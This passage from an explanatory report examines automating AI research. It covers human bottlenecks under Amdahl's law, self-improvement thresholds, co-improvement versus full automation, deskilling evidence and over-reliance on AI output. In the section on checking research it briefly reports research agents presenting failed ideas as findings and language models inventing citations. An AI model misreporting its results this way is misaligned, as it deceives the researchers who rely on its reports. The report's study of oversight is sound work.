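| 100 times faster | 20.8 hours (4.8 times) | 10.9 hours (9.2 times) |
| Instant | 20 hours (5 times) | 10 hours (10 times) |

Once the agents are fast, the company gains more from raising their share of the work from 80 to 90 per cent than from making them faster still. Suppose a job would take people 100 hours and agents do 80 per cent of it. Increasing the agents' speed from 10 times that of people to 100 times saves about 7 hours. Giving them half of the work people still do saves 9 hours at the lower speed and about 10 at the higher one.

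The same figures show how much keeping people slows the project. Before AI, the 20 human hours made the project 1.25 times as long as the other 80 hours alone. If agents do those 80 hours of work ten times faster, the human hours make the project 3.5 times as long as the agents' part alone, and if they do it a hundred times faster, 26 times as long. The people work as fast as before and may do their part just as well, but each generation of agents gives the company a stronger reason to ask whether it needs that part.

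Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and that staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The researcher can judge the results of one project while agents work on another. If each project takes 20 hours of her time, she can finish two in a 40-hour week, where one used to take two and a half weeks. Overlapping projects this way gives her the full factor of five, even with the slower agents, but no more than that. Her 20 hours may also grow if the agents write more for her to read. At 30 hours, a single project without overlap takes 38 hours and the gain falls to 2.6.

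People aren't the only slow part. Experiments need chips, and an agent that writes code in a minute still has to wait for the training run to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power for experiments and training, along with data and human labour, among the things that could hold back AI progress. It cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

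Waiting for chips limits what a company can gain by removing people. Suppose 20 of the agents' 80 hours are computing time on the chips, which no agent can shorten. With agents ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours with people and 26 without. With instant agents, it takes 40 hours with people and 20 without. In this example, keeping people at most doubles the time, however fast the agents become, and it adds less time if they read while the chips are busy. So the case for removing people weakens as work needs more computing, and it is weakest where every idea needs a long training run.

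### How much faster AI research has become

Measured speed-ups are much smaller than a factor of 52. In a 2025 trial, METR found that AI tools from early that year made experienced open-source developers less productive. Cunningham and colleagues call the study influential and use it to show that the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero in early 2025.

Later figures are higher, but they are self-reported. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much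 AI speeds them up.

The trial, the survey and the poll are not comparable enough to form a single trend, because they involved different people and tools, and only the trial avoided relying on the workers' own estimates. Better models probably explain part of the rise, though nobody can say how much.

Amdahl's law provides a rough check on the Anthropic figure. To produce four times as much in the same hours, a person can spend at most a quarter of the old time on each piece of work. So the staff must have stopped doing at least three-quarters of the work each piece used to take, and more if they also spent time instructing the agents and reading their output. Some people may well have managed that in March, but it is hard to believe as a median for the research teams, since by Anthropic's own ratings people were still closely directing about two-thirds of the work in August.

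Cunningham and colleagues ask what such gains mean for the next generation. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than one:

- how strongly research effort improves algorithms, which they put at about 1
- how strongly better algorithms improve AI capabilities, about 6.5
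- how much more research gets done when AI capabilities rise by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks

Nobody has measured the last of these directly, so they work out what it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as in Anthropic's poll, it rose about 9 per cent per point. A rise of 15 per cent per point would have made it more than nine times as high.

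So even a generous estimate puts the loop below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. They also warn that the inputs are very uncertain. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and the calculation doesn't include that growth.

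The pace of new models also doesn't show whether the threshold is near. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can start to amplify one another before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be fast without this amplification, for instance because a company buys more chips.

### The case for working together and the case for full automation

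Weston and Foerster (2025), who both worked at the Meta research laboratory FAIR, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI to do research with people. They call this co-improvement and claim that it is both faster and safer than aiming to remove people from the loop as soon as possible.

Weston and Foerster's argument for speed begins with the different strengths of people and current AI. Advances such as training on large sets of labelled images took researchers years of false starts, so anything that makes researchers better should bring the next advance sooner. Models also tend to improve at whatever developers train them for. Companies have worked hard on coding and the models have learned to code, but few have worked as hard on teaching models to choose a problem or design an experiment with a colleague. Weston and Foerster want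 benchmarks and training data for those skills.

Weston and Foerster argue that keeping people involved at every step is safer because it gives them more chances to steer. A system that improves itself might pursue a badly stated goal for a long time before anyone checks. They offer no experiment for either claim.

The best-known attempt at full automation is Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Foerster himself helped introduce it in 2024, with Chris Lu as first author, and Lu and colleagues published on it again in *Nature* in 2026. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its developers submitted three papers by a second version for blind review at a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

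One acceptance from three workshop submissions shows that the whole process can run without people, but it is weaker evidence that the research is good. Kirgis and colleagues point out that two NeurIPS committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Agents also write papers cheaply, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances, although Sakana's number of submissions is public.

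The stronger argument for full automation comes from cost and Amdahl's law. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. It also says research taste may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. If so, a company that organised its research around human judgement would have delayed its work for no benefit.

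In October 2026 Weston and others at Meta tested part of the case for collaboration. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent create benchmarks for other research agents. A good benchmark has to be hard, because a test that every model passes can't measure progress, so in this experiment lower scores from the tested models meant a better benchmark. It also has to be fair, so AI judges rejected broken or impossible tasks.

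The agent working alone made a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. On another benchmark, about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83 when a person described the aim in one sentence and 66 when a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. Detailed direction helped less on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where Opus 5 scored 91 after one sentence and 84 after the full specification.

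The comparison with the agent working alone is weak, because it was a single run and the agent had picked its own subject. The detailed specification also came with selected sources, so either the specification or the sources could have made the difference. A third benchmark gives cleaner evidence. After five rounds the agent was making little progress, and the researchers split the run in two. In one copy, a person told the agent to set longer jobs, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaved. The other copy carried on alone. A model not involved in the process later scored 49 on the benchmark built with human help and 84 on the one built without it.

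The three instructions had a large effect, but the result comes from one run and from a group that includes a leading advocate of co-improvement. It also seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose agents gained nothing from human ideas. The results probably differ because Chen's agents received benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked, so the agents could test for themselves whether an idea was good. Li's agent had to build the benchmark, so it could use guidance from a person with a clear view of what would make one worthwhile.

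Stopping to consult a person can also make the result worse. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on ten research tasks. It scored 0.39 when it couldn't ask the user questions, 0.36 when it was encouraged to ask and did so once, and 0.24 when it had to ask before every action and asked 92 questions. The replies were automatic messages to continue, so the agent was interrupted without getting any advice. Thoughtful answers could have made some of those questions worthwhile, but the agent was poor at choosing which ones to ask.

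The kind of collaboration that Weston and Foerster want is also rare in existing systems. Emami and colleagues reviewed the main AI scientist projects and found that most give people little to do between setting the goal and checking the final result. They describe one exception, in which a theorist used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a result that had gone unpublished for lack of time. The model planned and drafted the paper over eight rounds, while the theorist supplied missing context and corrected a false assumption in one of the proofs. Without an expert, the same process could have produced a polished paper with a false step in it. We can't tell from one case how often this works, but the theorist and the model did produce a paper together that neither had produced alone.

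### Whether "faster and safer" survives better models

Weston and Foerster expect AI to eventually surpass people on every measure of performance. That would weaken the claim that collaboration is faster, which depends on people and AI being good at different things. As AI overtakes people at more parts of research, people improve the result in fewer of them. By Amdahl's law, the time a person takes also limits the overall speedup more as AI speeds up the other parts. Li and colleagues expect their own results to change as models get stronger.

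On tasks with a quick and reliable score, keeping a person in the loop now mostly makes the result worse. For example, a company that required a person to choose each step in speeding up code would get slower code. There is no comparable evidence about deciding what to study or noticing that a whole approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and a clear acceptance from the original authors would be strong evidence against the claim that collaboration is faster.

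How far automation can go also depends on how quickly tests reveal mistakes. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI can't yet do natural science by itself, but they don't dispute that it might work alone in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. Making a new battery material can take months, and the result still needs interpreting. Feedback times in AI research span much of the range between these two. Chen's agents learned within about an hour whether a method worked on a small model. Finding out whether it works on the next flagship model may take a full training run, and a company can't afford many of those.

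Automation may also change which questions researchers study. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent. They attribute the narrowing to the appeal of problems that come with data and a number to improve. The evidence is from the natural sciences, but such problems are likely to appeal to AI researchers too, since agents do much better when there is a score. A laboratory could then speed up while neglecting the safety problems that are hardest to measure, and the speed-up figures would not show this neglect.

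Collaboration could be safer even if people are no better at research than the AI. A person who slightly lowers the average result but stops one disastrous training run could be well worth having, and neither of Vaccaro's analyses would show this because both compare average performance. Collaboration could therefore still be safer after it stops being faster, but a company would then have to give up speed for safety while its competitors may not. Weston and Foerster argue that nobody has to make that choice, which is largely why their position is attractive, but this is likely to be true only while people still improve the work.

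The safety claim holds only if people can tell a bad decision from a good one, often before the results are in. Having the final say doesn't give them that ability. The people who judged hotel reviews also had the final say, and they made the AI's answers worse.

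## Do people lose the skills they need to build and check AI?

The people who misjudged hotel reviews had never been good at judging them, so AI took no skill away from them. Most AI developers, by contrast, learned to write code, run experiments and recognise a bad result before AI could do much of this for them. They may lose some of that ability as agents take over the work, and people entering the field now may never acquire it.

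### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run industrial processes. She begins with a designer who wants to automate operators' work because he thinks they are unreliable. He can automate only what he knows how to automate, so the operators keep the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted on the aviation blog Inner Airmanship, 2018).

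One task left to human operators is to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. They need the manual skill to steady the process and the ability to work out what went wrong. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner.

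The cases that still reach the operator are also harder than the ones he used to practise on. Automation handles normal conditions, so he takes over when something is wrong and he needs more skill than usual. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching a process to controlling it.

The first operators to watch an automated plant had once run it by hand. Bainbridge worried that plants relied on that experience, which later operators would never have.

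Much of this also applies to an engineer whose agent repairs crashed training runs. If the agent fixes every ordinary crash, she sees only the ones it couldn't fix, and she has to handle them without the practice she used to get from ordinary crashes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more generally that overseeing AI agents wears away the abilities that overseers need. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

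Bainbridge's argument applies in full, though, only to work that people still have to take over as agents improve. The control system in a 1983 plant didn't get much better every few months, as AI agents do. Next year's agent may easily fix a crash that this year's can't, and then it no longer matters that the engineer has forgotten how.

Her two main claims are that experts get worse when they stop practising and that people who start out with automation never get as good. Both can be tested, but the test has to take the AI away, because a beginner can do excellent work with AI without learning anything from it. *Tool and Trainer?*, a 2025 paper on cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they perform alone afterwards.

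### Learning something new with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on skills that people never develop. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and fetching records and handling any that were missing.

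Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. They had to find errors, explain what code does and show that they understood the library's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, because a programmer can easily look up the syntax.

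The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way the difference is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, a gap of that size would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

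The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had made more errors, typically three, compared with one in the AI group. They learned how Trio works from some of those errors. For example, Trio gives a warning if a programmer starts a certain kind of function without telling the program to wait for it. A programmer who has to find out what the warning means learns one of the ideas on the quiz. With AI, most people's code worked the first time they ran it, so they never saw the warning.

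Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
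| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the programmers who didn't use AI, so they learned about as much as they would have without it. The twelve in the last three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and this half of the AI users accounted for the whole loss.

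That doesn't prove that asking better questions would have helped the low scorers. Nobody assigned people to these groups, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious to begin with. The groups are also tiny. But people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, which suggests that thinking matters more than the effort of typing.

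The people who had the assistant write everything took about 15 per cent less time than the programmers without AI, but they scored 39 per cent instead of 67. They would have had to work far faster than that to learn as much in a day by completing more tasks, and a second task done the same way might not have taught them much either.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects to people treating the trial as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The trial shows much less. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't measure whether the gap lasts. Participants worked with Trio, a library they might never use again, for a flat fee and under instructions to finish as fast as possible. Someone who needed Trio for her job might have stopped to read the code. Several AI users said afterwards that they wished they had read it, and one described feeling lazy.

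In other respects, the trial may understate the problem. People had to think about what to ask the chat assistant, and some spent several minutes writing a single question. An agent that takes a general request and returns finished work requires less of that thinking. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less understanding, but they haven't tested this.

Experienced programmers were affected too. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and the AI users scored lower at every level of experience. This matters for AI laboratories, where experts constantly have to learn new tools and methods. An engineer with ten years' experience can still be a beginner with a library her team adopted last month.

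### Longer studies and better results

There is much less evidence about how AI affects learning a profession, which takes years. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 study of elite skill formation, uses multi-year practice histories. It finds that people who started more recently practise in a different style, consistent with AI assistance. Lower skill alone doesn't explain the difference, and it doesn't come from established users taking up AI. But the study can't show that AI caused the difference and relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for that part of its argument, so the two are not independent evidence of harm.

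In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, a 2026 interview study of junior software developers, most participants said learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. These may well be the better questions, but working out the answers to simpler ones used to teach people something. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for this failure to develop a skill.

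Sankaranarayanan (2026) calls the missing understanding "epistemic debt". Programmers already use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that someone will have to fix later. Epistemic debt is a gap in the programmer's own knowledge, and it becomes a problem when the software breaks and she doesn't understand it well enough to repair it. The term is useful for describing the danger, but it doesn't tell us how often novices end up in this position.

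Some results are more encouraging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* mentions call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant and stayed faster when outages forced them to work without it, so they had evidently learned something. One likely reason is that they still had to hold the conversation themselves, so every suggestion was a worked example that they applied at once. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution also gets an example, but she doesn't have to apply it herself.

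Shen and Tamkin also cite studies that found neither lasting gains nor clear losses. In one, AI improved people's writing at work, but they did no better on later tasks without it. In another, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not once they lost access to it. The researchers compared this to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. This was no loss for the consultants, who had no data science skills to begin with, but it becomes a problem if their employer believes they can now check a data scientist's work.

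### Whether experts get worse

None of this shows whether experts forget what they already know. The best-known evidence on that comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish clinics introduced this software at the end of 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

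In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

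This study was observational, though some later papers call it a randomised trial. The confusion may have arisen because the clinics, once they had the software, chose at random on which dates to use it. But Budzyń and colleagues compared the months before the software was introduced with the months after, and nobody assigned patients or doctors to either period. The second group of patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The drop of six percentage points is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

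Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing boxes around growths may search less actively without them. She could perhaps correct that habit in a day or two if someone pointed it out, whereas a lost skill takes practice to restore. Either problem could delay a patient's diagnosis, and comparing detection rates doesn't show which one occurred.

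Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

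These pilots' physical skills held up better than their thinking skills, although Bainbridge had emphasised the loss of fine physical control. That is bad news for AI developers, whose work is nearly all thinking. However, there were only sixteen pilots, and nobody had tested them before they started flying automated aircraft, so some may always have been weak at navigating without a map.

An essay-writing experiment has had more publicity than either of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 adults write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) summarise the design and results in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Each person wrote for 20 minutes in each of three sessions over four months. Those who used the language model were worse at quoting from their essays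 straight afterwards. Scalp sensors also showed weaker connections between activity in different parts of their brains while they worked.

Mitchell and colleagues cite the brain measurements as early evidence that AI use may measurably impair cognition. But we would expect the same results if the AI did part of the writing, because people remember less of a text they didn't compose and their brain activity differs when they have less to do. To show deskilling, the researchers would need to find that the same people wrote worse essays without AI than they had before using it. Only 18 volunteers returned for a further session in which they switched conditions, too few to show whether this happened. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish a lasting decline, and treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis for their mathematical model.

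The evidence that experts get worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that AI can stop people from learning, and none of it comes from AI development. The colonoscopy result deserves the most weight because the study measured experts' real work without AI. If three months of routine AI use can worsen the unaided work of people who have done thousands of examinations, an AI laboratory has reason to test whether its own staff have lost skills, but the result falls well short of showing that they have.

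### What AI developers say about their own skills

The closest evidence from inside an AI laboratory is self-reported. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude in about 60 per cent of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it, so most were still closely involved in what Claude did.

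Many said they could now do more kinds of work. Back-end engineers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own charts and visualisations. One engineer surprised the company's designers with a good, complex interface, then told them that Claude had built it and he had only prompted it. Doing more kinds of work this way doesn't necessarily mean gaining the skills for it. Others did report learning, because they could try more ideas and get answers faster.

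The same change worried people who valued depth. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated documentation and code. This teaches her how the whole system fits together, and next month's bug may be in one of the parts she read about. When Claude takes her straight to the problem, she skips that reading. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it from memory, but now he has to ask the AI.

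Supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". One employee worried less about losing the ability to do the work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely on the tasks that mattered to them. A senior engineer said he mostly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, and that he had learned this by doing software engineering "the hard way". He thought that if he were earlier in his career, he would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

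His experience is an example of Bainbridge's last step. He can check Claude because of skills he built before Claude existed. Junior staff may find other ways to learn, and another senior engineer said that juniors who took their questions to Claude got better answers and learned faster. But that engineer was also sad that they came to him less often, and a senior colleague who never hears the questions is less likely to notice what a newcomer has misunderstood.

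These accounts are valuable because they come from people who do the work, but Anthropic didn't test anyone's ability to work without AI, so the accounts can't show how much skill anyone has lost. The answers weren't anonymous, which may have made staff more positive about their employer's product, and people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. People may also be poor judges of their own decline. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did sense that they had learned less with AI, but they gave their ratings just after a quiz that had exposed the gaps in their knowledge, and an engineer whose agent succeeds every day has no similar check.

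The survey is also old for this field. Staff were then using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and in the six months before the survey, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D, by the company's own ratings. If people get less practice when they delegate, staff have probably lost more practice since the survey.

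### Skills that nobody misses

Some of Anthropic's staff think this worry is misplaced. One said that he was certainly losing his skills as a software engineer, but that he no longer needed them and could get them back if he ever did. Another rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will return to the way it was. In an opinion piece, Deseret News (2025) similarly questions why it should matter that people have forgotten a skill they will never need again, if they get more work done with better results.

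High-level programming languages have already made many older skills unnecessary, which partly supports the view that losing some skills to AI is acceptable. One of Anthropic's engineers was glad to have learned about linked lists, a basic way of storing data that modern languages handle automatically, but said the important thing was what the code let him do. A colleague who also compared AI to high-level languages saw a drawback in that most engineers no longer understand in any depth how a computer handles memory.

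That drawback has been tolerable because a few specialists can keep a programming language working for everyone else. Agents are not yet as reliable as programming languages, so each user still needs to know enough to notice an agent's mistakes.

One reply is that people will gain new skills in place of the old ones. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted software engineering, suggests that expertise may shift towards designing whole systems, interpreting their context and knowing when to step in. These are real skills, and many people are getting more practice at them than ever. An engineer who directs five agents has to write five clear specifications and judge five results a day. Before, she might have written one specification a week for a junior colleague and judged the result.

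The new skills of specifying and judging code may depend on the old skill of writing it. A security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. It took experience to see the danger. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject, which also fits this idea. Everyone who now excels at the new skills seems to have learned to write code first, but until recently there was no other way to learn, so this doesn't prove that they had to.

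The quiz in Shen and Tamkin's trial tested understanding the library, reading code and finding errors. It left out writing code, the skill that people say they can do without if they have the other three. The AI group did worse on the quiz, so people don't pick up judgement automatically when AI writes the code. But the high scorers in that group show that people can pick it up while using AI, at least over half an hour. Seven of them asked the AI only about concepts, and they finished sooner than the average programmer without AI.

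The replacement argument is strongest for skills where the tool is reliable or where mistakes are obvious and do little harm. One of Anthropic's engineers said he had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. If he is right about himself, he has gained more than he lost. The argument is weakest where a worker needs the old skill to tell whether the tool has failed.

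### The skills that checking AI research takes

Suppose an agent reports that a new mix of training data raises a model's benchmark score by two points. To check this, a researcher has to read code, for instance to find out whether any of the benchmark's questions got into the training data. She also has to know what makes a comparison fair. If the agent trained the new model for longer than the old one, or ran the test five times and reported the best result, the two-point gain may mean nothing. And she has to ask whether the benchmark measures anything the company cares about.

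She could catch all of these problems even if she had forgotten a great deal of syntax and couldn't write a training program from memory. But she does need a good idea of how experiments go wrong, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down. As Bisht and colleagues point out, an unusually tidy result or an odd-looking curve can make an expert suspicious even if she can't fully explain why. Researchers also know which ideas several groups have tried and quietly dropped, and these failures rarely get published.

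Bisht and colleagues, who write about the natural sciences, give an example of how much can depend on this judgement. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that the accepted theory said was impossible. The easy conclusion was that he had made a mistake, and other scientists were hostile for years. He was right, and he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. A good checker has to reject most strange results as errors and still recognise the rare one that is real.

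Current models seem to be weak at recognizing when a hypothesis has failed. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models made simulated discoveries. The models could extend known results, but they consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Similarly, agents that tried to answer the questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers presented their failed ideas as findings. For now, people have to do this hard part of research, just as Bainbridge's operators had to deal with the faults that the control system couldn't handle.

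People probably learn this judgement from the work they now hand over. A researcher who spends weeks on a surprising improvement and then finds that a bug caused it will be suspicious of the next one. If an agent runs the experiment, finds the bug and reports only the corrected result, the research goes faster but she misses the lesson. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) fear a generation of scholars who can operate the tools of science but can't question the results. They present an argument without measurements, and describe their account of the risks as intentionally exaggerated.

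There are also reasons to expect AI researchers to keep this skill better than most people. Small experiments give them results quickly, so they have more chances to practise and to relearn what they have forgotten. They can ask the agent to show them its failures as well as its results. An agent that runs a hundred experiments also gives a researcher far more results to learn from than she could have produced herself, though it is up to her and her employer whether she looks at them.

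AI researchers have paid little attention to whether their tools weaken their own skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with any threat to people's thinking or mental health. However, a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and research on deskilling often appears in medical or human-computer interaction publications.

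None of the studies described here tested frontier AI researchers without AI and then retested the same people a year or two later. That would be the most direct way to find out whether they are losing the skills they need, and it wouldn't be especially hard. A laboratory could give its staff experiments with hidden faults, count how many they found without AI, and repeat the test each year with new faults of similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked employees for their name, team, years of experience and an estimate of how much they had used AI twelve months earlier. The company could use the names to contact the same people again, but it has no earlier test of their skills for comparison.

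## Do people still check what the AI produces?

A researcher who finds every planted fault in a yearly test may still miss the same kinds of faults in her daily work. During the test, she knows there is something to find and has time to look for it. On a working day, an AI agent sends her twenty results, most of them fine, and she has to decide how closely to check each one.

### Three ways a wrong result gets through

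Suppose an agent rewrites the program that removes duplicate documents from a model's training data. The new version also throws out most of the documents in Welsh, and the company adopts it anyway.

Perhaps nobody read the change. It was one of sixty that day, an automated reviewer approved it, and the company's rules didn't require a person to check it.

Or an engineer read every line but didn't understand the code. Agents had written this part of it before he arrived, and he didn't know that the new comparison method makes most Welsh pages look alike.

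Or an engineer understood the code but deferred to the agent. The cleaned data was smaller than she expected, but she approved the change because the agent had written that this was normal for a stricter filter.

These are all cases of over-reliance, but they need different remedies. More time for review would help with the change that nobody read, but it would do little for the engineer who had already read every line. Training might help him, but it wouldn't have helped his colleague, who had the knowledge and didn't use it.

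*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than an attitude. Too much trust can lead to it, but so can a wish to save time or reduce a workload. An engineer who thinks poorly of an agent may still approve its work without checking it in order to finish for the day.

The software records a reviewer's approval the same way whether they spent an hour on the change or four seconds. Most of the available data therefore show only whether somebody looked and whether they wrote anything down.

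### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking into the matter oneself. In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied it in students and airline pilots, who did simulated flight tasks with automated aids. People can go wrong by following an aid when it is mistaken, or by overlooking a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In an AI laboratory, an engineer might apply a bad fix because an agent recommended it, or assume that a training run is healthy because the agent monitoring it has raised no alarm.

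In experiments on automation, people who felt accountable for how they used it checked it more often and made fewer errors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite this result in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* to support their proposal that auditors question researchers about their own work. But people who feel accountable may be more careful to begin with. Holding an engineer accountable for every change her agents produce also doesn't guarantee that she will feel accountable for each one, especially when they produce dozens a day.

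*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer must understand enough to see when to step in and have enough control to do it. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the power to prevent it. An engineer who must sign off sixty changes before the end of the day is close to that position.

Language models give people new reasons to defer to AI. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents also used shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on separate parts of a program).

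These shortcuts worked better when people did the writing. Someone who cites a court case has usually at least seen it, but a language model can make one up. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a brief with six citations to cases that didn't exist. Tests are also less useful when the agent that wrote the code wrote them too, because it may have misunderstood the task both times.

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An engineer who reads the agent's summary of an experiment before looking at the data is in this position. Designers can make people commit to a view first, but Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

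Some deference to AI is sensible, as the experiments on fake hotel reviews showed. Ibrahim and colleagues also count unwarranted distrust as a failure, since it leads people to ignore good advice.

Researchers have also looked for over-reliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI going wrong. Three language models labelled 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025, and an incident counted only if all three agreed. The number of cases rose as more people used AI, and over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of incidents. This is consistent with people being about as prone to over-reliance as before but having more opportunities for it, although the database misses errors that nobody noticed or reported.

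### Need, capacity and what people actually check

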